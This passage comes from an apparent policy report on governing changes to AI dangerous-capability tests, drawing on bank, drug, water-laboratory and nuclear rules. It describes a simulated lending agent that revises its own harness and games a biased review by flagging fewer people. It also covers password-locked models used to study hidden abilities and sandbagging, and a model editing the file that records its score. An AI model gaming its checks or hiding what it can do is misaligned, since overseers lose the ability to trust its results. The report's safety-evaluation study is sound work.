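American bank regulators rely more on general advice about managing models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance, a 2011 document known as SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that independent experts challenge a model and that banks generally validate it before first use. If an urgent need makes validation before first use impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

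The guidance doesn't require notice or approval when a bank changes a model, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Under the guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose as well as the amount of money involved. By that reasoning, a test used to decide whether M1 needs safeguards would deserve close review even if a particular change to it had only a small effect.

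The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems, but other kinds of AI remain covered. A US bank that replaced a conventional statistical check with an AI judge could therefore move that check outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI on their own.

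*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated an AI agent system in lending that screens alerts about customers and can revise its own harness when a regulator reinterprets a rule. A program tested each proposed revision on past cases and accepted it only if it reduced the targeted type of error by a statistically significant amount and made no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong. The program accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of cases.

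Without the gate, the system accepted any revision that reduced the errors found by the simulated staff. The staff reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of those the system had cleared, so they found false alarms but few of the customers it had wrongly cleared. The system therefore reduced the number of errors found by flagging fewer people. It adopted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. The invented developer's staff made a similar mistake when they checked only the successes of M1's successor.

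Akhtyamov used a simple rule with random errors in place of a language model, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often real AI systems would propose harmful changes. The experiment does show how a series of apparent improvements can weaken a test when the sample of errors is biased. It also shows a limit of checking new methods against old answers. When the gate used answers from before the rule changed, it rejected every proposal, including correct ones. Somebody had to update the answers first, and a mistake in the update would have caused the gate to make wrong decisions.

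### Why percentages work better for capital than for AI scores

A regulator could apply the banks' percentages to AI tests by treating a fall in a dangerous-capability score like a fall in risk-weighted assets. Under that rule, a new grader that reduced the number of tasks counted as solved by M1's successor from 104 to 97, a fall of 6.7%, would require prior notice but not approval. So would Anthropic's update to its virology test, which lowered Claude Opus 5's score by 6.8%. But the new grader would remove the need for additional safeguards, while Anthropic's update left Claude Opus 5 far above the company's benchmark.

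The same percentages would mean nearly the same thing for two bank portfolios of equal size. Risk-weighted assets can be added across mortgages, company loans and credit cards, and each euro removed lowers the minimum capital by eight cents, whichever type of loan it comes from. There is no comparable way to convert points on a hacking test into points on a virology test.

Capital is also an indirect measure of danger, because nobody knows exactly how many borrowers will default, and a model that lowers the capital requirement may be more accurate than the old one. The thresholds work because they measure how much the bank gains from the change, which the supervisor can calculate without knowing the true risk. An AI regulator could similarly ask which safeguards the developer would no longer need, and for which models. This test would cover the new grader for M1's successor but not the virology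 update. It would work less well for a company that relies on an overall judgement of risk.

The insurance approach partly solves the problem of the missing unit. The invented developer could propose a separate limit for each test, perhaps 2 points for hacking, where M1 is close to the threshold, and 10 for virology, where its score is far from any decision threshold. An outside body would have to approve these limits before the developer used them, as well as any later loosening. But the limits would need revising as scores changed. If a later model came within 3 points of the virology threshold, a 10-point limit would let the developer reverse the result with a change classed as minor under its approved policy.

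## How do drug regulators and testing laboratories treat changes to test methods?

Financial regulators judge a change of method largely by how much the firm would gain from it. Drug regulators and the bodies that oversee testing laboratories care more about whether the new method still detects what the old one did. Chemists can often settle that by experiment, because they can prepare a sample with known contents and see whether the method detects them.

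A drug maker tests its own products, as an AI developer tests its own models. To sell a new drug in the US, it needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its application includes a specification, which lists the tests, the procedure for each one and the range of results that counts as a pass, similar to an AI developer's threshold. In an example from FDA guidance, the test measures how much active ingredient the product contains, the procedure is high-pressure liquid chromatography (HPLC), and the product passes if the result is 98.0% to 102.0%.

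In HPLC, a pump pushes the dissolved drug through a packed column. Substances take different times to come through, and a detector records a peak for each. The analyst compares the drug's peak with the peak from a reference standard, a sample of the same drug with known purity.

Suppose the drug in a batch of tablets has partly broken down in storage, leaving 97.0% of the stated amount plus 1.5% of a breakdown product. A method that separates the two substances gives a result of 97.0%, and the batch fails. A faster method might not separate them, so the result would be 98.5% and the batch would pass.

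### Four routes for a change

Under 21 CFR 314.70, a company must notify the FDA of every change to the conditions in its approved application. The current text, in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The FDA's guidance explains where changes to tests of the finished drug belong:

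| Route | Potential for harm | When the company may sell the affected product | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | Widening the pass range; dropping a test; adopting a method that no longer separates impurities |
| 30 days' notice | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | Most other changes to the official procedure |
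| Notice with immediate effect | Moderate | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | Adding a new test with its own procedure and pass range |
| Annual report | Minimal | At once | Narrowing the pass range |

During the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval after all, or that information is missing. If a change took effect immediately and the FDA later rejects it, the agency can order the company to stop selling the affected product.

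Letting a company add a test immediately makes sense because a delay would only deprive patients of an extra check. If the company has overestimated the new test, the old ones are still in place. Replacing a test is riskier. The regulation allows changes of method that increase assurance to take effect immediately, but under the guidance on specifications, the FDA normally gets 30 days to disagree with a change to the official procedure for a finished drug, even if the company considers the revised procedure better.

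Drug regulators apply lighter rules to changes in tests done earlier in production. A company usually gives 30 days' notice when it relaxes a pass range for a raw material, but it normally needs approval to relax the range for the finished drug. An AI regulator could similarly apply lighter rules to a quick test during training than to the test used to decide whether a model needs safeguards.

Under these rules, the invented AI developer would need approval to raise its threshold from 50% to 60%, but could lower it to 40% and mention this in an annual report. The nuclear rule requires approval for changing a limit in either direction. The developer could also immediately add a separate test of 50 phishing tasks, but it shouldn't be able to pool them with the existing 200 tasks and treat this as adding a test. If M1's successor solved 104 of the old tasks and 10 of the new ones, pooling would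 lower its score from 52% to 45.6%, below the 50% threshold.

The FDA also lets a company include alternative procedures in its application, but uses the official one to decide whether a drug complies. A similar rule could suit AI developers. The hypothetical developer could try a new AI judge every week in its daily work, as long as it used the reviewed grader to produce the score for the release decision.

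### Agreeing in advance which parts are binding

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, has developed a more flexible approach. Its Q12 guideline, which the FDA adopted as *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021), introduces "established conditions". These are the legally binding parts of an application, and the company must notify the regulator if it changes them. The company proposes and justifies which parts should be binding and what kind of notice or approval a change to each should need. The regulator decides whether to accept these proposals.

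Everything else in the application is supporting information. The company can change it without telling the regulator, but must manage and record the change internally, and inspectors may check those records. The guideline warns companies against describing their methods in less detail just because fewer parts are binding. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would gain less from a vague framework, because the developer would have to describe its whole pipeline before arguing about which parts should be binding.

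The better a company understands its test method, the fewer details of the method need to be binding. If the company has tried its HPLC method only at 30 °C with one brand of column, it would probably have to make both the temperature and the brand binding. A company that has studied how temperature and different columns affect the results could instead propose performance conditions. For example, the method might have to separate the drug from its breakdown product, measure a known amount to within 1%, and give nearly the same result when repeated. The company could then switch to another brand of column without notice if the method still met those conditions.

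The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 guideline analytical procedure development* distinguishes a minimal approach to developing test methods from an enhanced one, in which the company learns more about what affects the method. The company can state the performance it needs in an "analytical target profile" before choosing a technique. It can then judge later versions of the method against that fixed goal, even if it replaces most of the equipment.

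By the same reasoning, AI judges' exact instructions would be binding for now, because changing them has had large effects in small experiments and nobody can predict those effects well. The token budget might need only a minimum, such as 50 million tokens per task, since a larger budget rarely makes a model look less capable. A developer could gain more freedom to change its judge's instructions by showing that different versions lead to the same verdicts on a large set of answers.

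Drug companies have a strong reason to want this flexibility. ISPE's *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management* describes an improvement to one test method for products sold in 176 countries. Introducing it in all of them would have required 6,364 licences and taken at least ten years. ISPE is a pharmaceutical industry association, and the example is probably extreme, but AI developers could face a similar problem if each country reviewed their tests separately.

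The ICH guideline also lets regulators approve a company's plan for a change before the company has the study results. The plan describes the change, the studies the company will run and the criteria the results must meet. If the results meet those criteria, the company can use a simpler procedure, such as notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply. US regulators accept similar plans for medical devices that contain AI ("How can a boundary hold when the model changes with every training run?").

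### What a water laboratory may change on its own

US factories and sewage works that discharge wastewater under a federal permit generally have to monitor it with methods approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Like AI developers, they benefit from reassuring results, but the rule 40 CFR 136.6 lets laboratories modify many of these methods without review. The EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2012) expanded the lists of permitted and forbidden changes.

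| Allowed if performance is equivalent | Not allowed under this rule |
|---|---|
| Using equipment from another manufacturer | Changing how the laboratory collects or preserves samples, or how long it keeps them |
| Replacing manual preparation with automated preparation | Changing the underlying chemistry |
| Adding chemicals in a different order, if this doesn't affect the chemistry | Measuring a different chemical form of the pollutant |
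| Changing the calibration range, if it still covers the legal limit | Modifying a method that itself defines what it measures |

The laboratory must show that the modified method meets the approved method's quality-control criteria in the kind of wastewater it will test. Good results in clean water aren't enough, because other substances in wastewater can interfere. The laboratory must also tell the permitting authority that it intends to use a modified method. The notice can be one sentence and need not describe the change, but the laboratory must keep a full description and its test results for auditors. If it isn't sure whether the rule allows a modification, it should ask for approval first.

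The ban on changing how samples are collected and stored is sensible because careful analysis can't recover a pollutant that has already evaporated. The choice of model version matters in AI testing for a similar reason. If the invented developer tests a version of M1 that refuses most dangerous tasks, a better grader won't show what the model could have done.

The last restriction in the table is the most awkward for AI. Cadmium is the same metal whatever method a laboratory uses to measure it, but "oil and grease" is defined as whatever the approved method extracts from the water with the solvent hexane. Another solvent might extract a different mixture, and neither result would be the true one. The EPA therefore doesn't consider results from different methods directly comparable.

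M1's score of 46% is more like a measurement of oil and grease than one of cadmium, because its meaning depends on the method. It is the share of 200 particular tasks that M1 solved with a particular harness and budget. Applied literally, the water rule would bar the developer from changing any part of that method without approval. That would be too strict for a grader that only checks whether M1 broke into a practice system, because the developer can test a new grader on cases with known answers. The case for outside review is stronger when the developer replaces half the tasks, because that changes what the score means.

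The EPA can still approve a new method for oil and grease. Its *Alternate Test Procedures* explains that since 2018 EPA protocols have specified the data a developer needs to show that such a method is comparable to the approved one. Nationwide approval requires studies in several laboratories and a public rulemaking. In the meantime, a single facility can ask an EPA regional office for permission to use the method. The exemption from review also doesn't cover drinking water methods or biological tests.

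National approval can be slow. In 1995 the EPA began developing a method for measuring PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The method can measure 209 individual compounds, whereas the approved methods measured only seven commercial mixtures. Some states were already requiring it in permits by 2012, but that year the EPA postponed its decision on national approval after industry groups criticised the validation study and raised concerns about cost and compliance. Some of the criticism may have been fair, but companies also had an obvious reason to oppose a method that could find more pollution. AI developers might have a similar reason to oppose better elicitation.

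A written test method should make clear which parts the regulator does not allow laboratories to change. Under DoD EDQW's *Identifying and Performing Modifications to Methods* (2025), a US Defense Department memo on environmental testing, a laboratory may not modify a step if the method uses "shall", "must" or "require" for it. An AI developer could mark its evaluation plan in the same way, so that an engineer who wants to move a test to cheaper computers can see whether the memory settings are binding.

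### Approving the laboratory instead of each method

Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, an accreditation body checks whether a laboratory is competent. Traditionally, the body lists the exact methods it has assessed, and the laboratory needs another assessment before adding or modifying one. Many accreditation bodies now also offer a "flexible scope". The association of European accreditation bodies sets its members' rules for these scopes (EA, 2023).

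Under a flexible scope of accreditation, the accreditor assesses the laboratory's ability to develop and validate methods within agreed boundaries. The laboratory can then modify a method and report the results as accredited without asking the accreditor first. It must validate the change, have an authorised person approve it, and keep an up-to-date list of its accredited activities. If validation fails, the laboratory can't issue accredited reports with that method until it has found and fixed the problem. *Flexible scope of accreditation for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories*, a policy from the Irish accreditor INAB, stresses that flexibility doesn't reduce the amount of validation required.

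The accreditor later examines some of the laboratory's changes, and looks more closely where the risk is higher. If the laboratory has managed its changes badly, the accreditor can narrow or withdraw the flexibility without ending the accreditation. This penalty is useful because the laboratory then has to go back to asking permission.

Random sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than isolated ones. Suppose an AI developer makes 40 changes a year and an accreditor examines 8 at random. If the developer has wrongly treated one change as harmless, the accreditor has a 20% chance of examining it. If the developer has made five such mistakes, the chance of examining at least one rises to about 69%. An accreditor should therefore choose some changes deliberately, such as those that lowered a score close to a threshold, and sample the rest.

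Accreditors can grant flexibility in degrees. *Flexible Scopes* (2025), from the accreditor PJLA, describes a scale from F0, which allows no changes, to F5. F1 lets a laboratory test a new material or adopt the latest revision of a standard method. EA advises accreditors to consider how familiar they are with an activity, because the skills needed for a new one may not yet be clear. This is a good reason to start AI developers near the bottom of such a scale, since an accreditor can hardly certify that a team is good at eliciting dangerous abilities if experts don't agree on how to judge that skill.

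### What could replace a sample of known strength?

Chemists check a modified method by testing it on samples whose contents they know. For example, a laboratory measures 2.0 micrograms of cadmium per litre in wastewater, adds another 10, and measures again. A perfect method would give 12.0. If the result is 11.4, the method has detected 9.4 of the added 10 micrograms, a recovery of 94%. The water rule requires regular checks like this, and tests of clean water to make sure the method doesn't detect pollutants that aren't there.

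AI developers could build similar checks for parts of a pipeline:

| Laboratory check | Possible AI equivalent | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | A program that attempts none of the tasks | A grader that gives credit for nothing |
| Known amount in clean water | A script that carries out a known solution to each task | A task that is impossible or that the harness has broken |
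| Control sample from an outside supplier | Answers that outside experts have already marked | A grader that is too strict or too lenient |
| Known amount added to the actual wastewater | A copy of the model with an ability that the developer has added and hidden | Elicitation that fails to find what the model can do |

The first two take little effort and should work well for tasks that a program can grade. They would still miss some problems. A script can show that the grader accepts one correct solution, but some of Terminal-Bench's graders rejected other valid solutions.

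Marked answers are harder to produce when grading requires judgement, as it did in the medical scribe audit. A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by inserting errors into correct laboratory instructions, so it knows where they are. A judge that misses many planted errors is unreliable. But planted errors may be more obvious than the ones models make, so a judge could do well on this test and badly in practice.

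Older models are convenient reference samples, especially open-weight ones, since an outside body can keep a copy that nobody can withdraw. Retesting them can show that a method has drifted, but not that it was accurate to begin with, because their "known" abilities are mostly scores from earlier tests. If the old harness missed half of what a model could do, matching its score would only reproduce the mistake. Real incidents provide firmer evidence, at least of the minimum a model can do. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a cyber test that found those same models incapable of breaking into real systems would be wrong.

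Hiding an ability in a model is the closest equivalent to adding cadmium to wastewater. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. It was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could be a problem if a model can do things that no available expert can demonstrate.

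The invented developer could use this technique to compare two elicitation methods. It trains a copy of M1's successor to solve 24 spare tasks that the original couldn't solve, but only when the prompt contains a password. A separate team, which doesn't know the password, tries both methods on the copy. The old method recovers 20 of the 24 solutions (83%) and a cheaper one recovers 9 (38%). The developer should reject the cheaper method even if both give the unaltered model the same score, because the cheaper one is worse at finding an ability the copy is known to have.

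The main weakness is that an artificial lock may not resemble the reasons a model normally underperforms. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues found in *The Elicitation Game* that the way they hid an ability affected how hard it was to recover. Prompting worked against both an ordinary password lock and a more robust one on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning broke the more robust lock on a programming task. A recovery rate of 83% therefore applies to one kind of hidden ability, and the developer can't assume its method finds 83% of everything M1's successor can do.

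A developer could also tune its method to the locks it expects. Water laboratories guard against a similar problem by getting some control samples from an outside source. An outside body could likewise prepare the altered models and keep the passwords. It could use harmless abilities instead of teaching a model to make pathogens, though the comparison with dangerous tasks would be less direct. Because these reference models are imperfect, a high recovery rate shouldn't exempt a new method from review, but a poor one is a good reason to block it.

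## What goes wrong when firms classify their own changes?

Nuclear operators, banks and drug makers usually decide first which duty a change triggers. A regulator can step in only if the firm picks the right category and sends any notice it owes, and someone reads that notice. The invented developer could wrongly record a new grader as a routine software update, recognise that the grader is material but never tell anyone, or send a notice that nobody reads. Stricter categories might prevent the misclassification, but they wouldn't ensure that someone reads the notice.

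### JPMorgan: a warning that the regulator didn't question

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank limited the office's trading partly through value-at-risk (VaR), which JPMorgan calculated as the daily loss it expected a portfolio to exceed on only about one trading day in 20.

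In January the office's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million while staff finished a new VaR model. According to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight, although the positions had become no safer. This ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. By the end of March the portfolio had a face value of about $157 billion, triple that at the start of the year.

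The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, had approved the model. JPMorgan's own investigation found that the group had been under pressure to finish quickly and had required little testing against past losses. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

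Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that JPMorgan notified its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), of hundreds of breaches of internal risk limits. OCC officials told the Senate hearing that they had focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag. The subcommittee criticised the OCC for failing to question the new model.

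The main failure with the model change was therefore that nobody examined the notice. The bank also withheld the office's results from some regular reports. According to Mother Jones, managers pressed traders to change how they calculated losses so as to understate them by some $660 million. An approval rule for VaR models wouldn't have covered that change.

Outside approval would plausibly have helped at JPMorgan. A size test like the EU's 15% threshold for credit models would have caught a 50% drop, and a reviewer with a few weeks could have found the spreadsheet error. The old model would have kept showing a breach during the review, but the bank might have raised the limit again, as it had in January. JPMorgan's own approval process failed because the reviewers were rushed, and an AI developer's internal review board could come under the same pressure in the week before a release.

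### San Onofre: changes missing from the paperwork

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. The company used the 50.59 process, under which the operator decides whether a change needs approval, and got licence amendments only for related changes to the technical specifications. In January 2012, after about 11 months of use, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. The company permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

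The physical harm was tiny. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), the NRC's own review, put the radiation dose to a member of the public at about one two-millionth of the annual limit. It traced the wear to a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than the designers had expected. The NRC cited the company for failing to check the design properly and rated the failure as having low to moderate safety significance.

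#### What the company left out

In its paperwork, the company identified three groups of changes to analysis methods that needed a full evaluation, and concluded that none required approval. After the leak, investigators compared the paperwork with the plant's safety report. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), at least 14 method changes were missing from the company's initial screening. A senior NRC inspector thought the company should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer programs in one section of the safety report.

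This doesn't prove that any of the missing changes needed approval. NRC staff said the company might have properly screened out some of them, but staff no longer had enough information to tell. The rule didn't require the company to keep records of changes it had screened out. If the invented developer kept records only of the changes it considered material, an investigator would have the same difficulty checking the rest.

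The company clearly misclassified one change. It had replaced a program called ANSYS with another called ABAQUS to calculate stresses in the reactor's cooling system. The company treated this as a revision of part of the existing method, and reported that the two programs' results in sample calculations were within 1% of each other. NRC inspectors decided that it was a switch to a different method, so the company should have checked whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS "for the intended application". They recorded a minor violation but concluded that the change hadn't needed a licence amendment, because other plants had used ABAQUS in "similar" applications.

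That conclusion was doubtful. The inspector who wrote it later conceded that his plan was "probably flawed", since he hadn't looked for explicit approval of the intended use. Two NRC branch chiefs thought the agency shouldn't have closed the matter. The regional office defended the decision by citing a licence under which another plant had used ABAQUS to analyse pipes. After months of investigation, specialists at the same regulator still disagreed about how to classify one change.

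The rule did not cover the analysis closest to the actual fault, the designers' model of water and steam flow, which had underestimated how harsh conditions would be. The safety report had never described the flow model for the old generators, so the company had no written method to depart from. One inspector told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the change therefore didn't legally meet the criterion on methods.

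#### What the NRC did with the information

In June 2006 the company told the NRC that it planned to replace the generators under 50.59, and it described the main design changes. In 2009, about when installation began, a three-person NRC team reviewed the paperwork for the first reactor as part of a routine inspection and found nothing wrong.

The team had little time or experience. Two members had been fully qualified for about 14 months, and the third was still in training. The inspector responsible for the generators was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and spent two or three days on the package. He told investigators that he would now immediately issue a violation if he found such an omission and the company couldn't justify it. One of the branch chiefs who reviewed the package later said that a routine inspection didn't allow enough hours to do it properly.

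Notices sent after changes worked little better. In a sample of 21 updated safety reports from various plants, NRC staff reviewed only 5 within the required 90 days and took more than a year to review 9. Only two of the reviews mentioned the operators' summaries of changes made without approval. One project manager thought another group in the headquarters office read the summaries, while a second thought regional inspectors used them for something else. Both described the reviews as a low priority.

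At San Onofre, then, the operator misclassified the change, paperwork was missing, and the NRC barely examined the notices it received. It is less clear whether requiring approval would have prevented the leak. The NRC's former regional administrator called the generators "basically unlicensable" and said a full review would have raised good questions. For instance, the design allowed steam to make up as much as 95% of the volume of the steam-water mixture, while no other plant went above 90%. But he also said that a licence amendment review wouldn't have validated the design.

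Another former senior official, who had run the NRC's reactor office, argued that the 50.59 process isn't meant to catch bad equipment and wouldn't have stopped the leak. Dapas and colleagues likewise thought the problems with the process were only loosely related to the technical cause. All of these officials spoke after the tubes had failed, and the agency had a reason to defend its oversight. A full review would plausibly have exposed the unusual steam level, though the reviewers might still have accepted the company's explanation. Requiring approval only for the omitted computer programs would probably have done much less, since nobody traced the wear to them.

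### Boeing 737 MAX: reviewers assessed an older version

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down automatically in certain conditions. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had described MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a system for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after its first safety assessment, the company extended the software to low-speed flight. MCAS could now move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

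The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't given the FAA any certification documents detailing this revision. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they didn't. The training officials left MCAS out of their 2017 report on what pilots needed to learn. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled those officials, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

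Boeing also rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, below the two most serious categories, which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, but the House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't share that result with the FAA.

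The central failure, though, was that notice of the change reached the flight-test staff but not the engineers and training officials who were making decisions based on the old version. An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling an outside cyber evaluator about a new harness but not telling the regulator who relies on the evaluator's report.

Boeing already needed the FAA's approval, and it got it. A second approval based on the same outdated description would have achieved nothing. If Boeing had needed approval for the revised software itself, an engineer might well have questioned its reliance on a single sensor. But the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, so the benefit would have depended on who did the review.

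A member of the public later urged the NRC to learn from the Boeing crashes before loosening its rules on digital controls. In a draft reply, NRC staff (2020) said the cases weren't comparable, because the FAA was approving something new while 50.59 covers changes to plants that already have a licence. That legal distinction is fair, but AI developers also revise their tests between a first assessment and a release, so the Boeing case may be the closer parallel for them.

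### How often do firms get the category right?

We can learn little from disasters about how well firms classify their own changes, because investigators rarely study the changes that went well. US nuclear operators carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year under 50.59, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. By 2014, operators at 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under this process, and another 6 had done so after a licence amendment. The former head of the reactor office said these replacements had otherwise caused the NRC no trouble.

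He also cited an NRC review of 12 years of inspections of the 50.59 process, which had produced 138 findings, all of low safety significance. Inspectors looked at only a small share of the roughly 590,000 screenings and evaluations in that period, so dividing 138 by that total, which gives about 0.02%, greatly understates the error rate.

A better estimate uses only the decisions that inspectors examined. Under the 2008 procedure, they inspected each site every three years and examined between 18 and 37 decisions each time. If about 60 sites had four inspections each, the inspectors examined between 4,300 and 8,900 decisions. The 138 findings would then be roughly 1.5% to 3% of the decisions examined.

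Even this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Inspectors chose riskier changes, which may contain more mistakes than the rest. But minor violations, such as the misclassified switch to ABAQUS, were not counted as findings, and inspectors missed some errors. For example, the 2009 inspection of San Onofre would count as evidence that the company had classified its changes correctly.

Inspectors also checked a much smaller share of the changes that operators had screened out than of those that received a full evaluation. At average rates, a plant with two reactors would make about 2,850 screening decisions in three years and send about 30 changes on to a full evaluation. The San Onofre team examined 8 evaluations, about a quarter of the expected number, but only 15 screened-out changes, or about 0.5%. Inspectors were therefore unlikely to catch an operator that wrongly screened out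 a change.

A firm can also classify most of its changes correctly and still miss many of the important ones. Suppose the invented developer makes 200 changes in a year, of which 190 are trivial and 10 could alter a decision about safeguards. If it classifies every trivial change correctly but mistakes 4 of the other 10 for trivial ones, it is right 98% of the time but misses 40% of the important changes.

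The three cases have the opposite bias. People remember them because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often a wrong classification leads to harm. They also leave out useful changes that an approval rule would have delayed, and cases where a regulator approved a change that later failed, though the 737 MAX is partly such a case.

An outside body could get better evidence by drawing changes at random from a developer's complete log and having a reviewer classify them without seeing the developer's classification. If the reviewer found no mistakes in 300 changes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The body would need a separate, larger sample of changes to graders, elicitation and thresholds, since a random draw would be mostly typo corrections. It would also need two reviewers for difficult cases, because the NRC's specialists couldn't agree about ABAQUS.

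## How can a boundary hold when the model changes with every training run?

Nuclear and water-testing rules for changing a method assume that the thing being tested stays the same, so any difference between the old and new results must come from the method. A nuclear operator revises its pressure calculation for an unchanged containment, and a water laboratory can try a new method on a sample it has already measured. AI developers often change the model and the test together. A new model may come with a new harness, harder tasks and a newer AI judge, partly because the old test no longer suits it. Its published score then combines the effects of the training and the new method, and nobody can separate them from that score alone.

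### Separating the model from the method

Suppose the invented developer adopts a stricter grader, which rejects break-ins that relied on unintended shortcuts, such as a password left in the practice system by mistake. Under this grader, M1's score falls from 46% to 39%. The developer then trains a new model, M2. A bridging study with both models and both graders gives four results:

| | Old grader | New grader | Effect of the grader |
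|---|---|---|---|
| **M1** | 46% (92 tasks) | 39% (78 tasks) | −7 points |
| **M2** | 55% (110 tasks) | 48% (96 tasks) | −7 points |
| **Effect of the model** | +9 points | +9 points | |

M2 would have scored 55%, 9 points above M1, under the grading method in force when the developer set the 50% threshold. It would have crossed the threshold and needed additional safeguards, but the change of grader lowered its score by 7 points. If the developer publishes only the score it obtained at each release, outsiders see 46% for M1 and 48% for M2, so the new model seems slightly more capable and still below the threshold.

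The developer can use the same four results to reset the threshold. Both models scored 7 points lower under the new grader, so a model at the old threshold of 50% should now score about 43%, which becomes the new threshold. M2 is 5 points above the threshold under both graders, with 55% under the old one and 48% under the new one. These figures are subject to sampling error ("How far can a change of method move a safety result?"), so the developer should repeat the runs if a model scores close to 43%.

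The developer might object that it always meant the 50% threshold to count genuine break-ins, so the old grader was wrong and M2 really is below the threshold. Whether that's right depends on how the 50% was chosen. If experts decided that a model is dangerous once it can genuinely solve half the tasks, the threshold can stay at 50% when the grader is corrected. But if they chose 50% after looking at earlier models' scores under the old grader, the threshold has to change with the grader. The developer should have to argue openly for keeping 50%, because doing so lets M2 through when the old test would have stopped it. Until an outsider accepts the argument, 43% is the safer threshold.

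A change of harness is harder to bridge than a change of grader, because the developer has to run M2 in the old harness too. That may be impossible if M2 needs settings that the old software doesn't support. The developer would then have to estimate the effect of the change from other models that run in both harnesses, and assume that M2 resembles them.

### When one conversion doesn't fit both models

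The effect of the grader might also differ between models. Suppose M2 relies on shortcuts much more than M1, so the stricter grader lowers its score from 55% to 41% instead of 48%. M2 is now 9 points ahead of M1 under the old grader but only 2 points ahead under the new one, and there are at least three ways to convert the threshold:

- Subtracting M1's loss of 7 points gives 43%, which M2 doesn't reach.
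- Subtracting M2's loss of 14 points gives 36%, which M2 exceeds.
- Drawing a straight line between the two models' results gives about 40%, which M2 just exceeds.

Testing more models would help show whether M1 or M2 is the unusual one, but it wouldn't settle what to do about M2. Someone has to read the 28 answers that the new grader rejected. If M2 edited the file that records its score, the break-in is weak evidence about attacks on real systems. But if M2 found a real weakness that the task's author had overlooked, it deserved the credit the old grader gave it. Someone outside the developer should probably read the answers, since the developer's decision about safeguards depends on what they show.

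Scores on a saturated test can't be converted into scores on a harder one, because the saturated test barely distinguishes between models. Suppose two later models solve 194 and 196 of the 200 tasks, and the developer replaces the tasks with 100 harder ones, on which the same models score 31% and 58%. Experts have to decide afresh which score on the harder tasks would justify a second, higher level of safeguards, because the old results can't be used to set that threshold. But the model that scored 31% should keep the safeguards it needed under the old test, since switching to harder tasks didn't make it less dangerous.

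A bridging study measures a change after the developer has devised it. Regulators and researchers have also tried to decide beforehand how much an AI product may change. They have approved plans for future changes, exempted changes foreseen in an earlier assessment, compared each new model with one already judged safe, and made claims about a training procedure instead of a single model.

### Approving the plan instead of each change

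Makers of medical AI software, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, improve it by retraining it on new data. Each significant update would normally need a new submission to the FDA. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can instead ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change plan along with the product. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without asking again.

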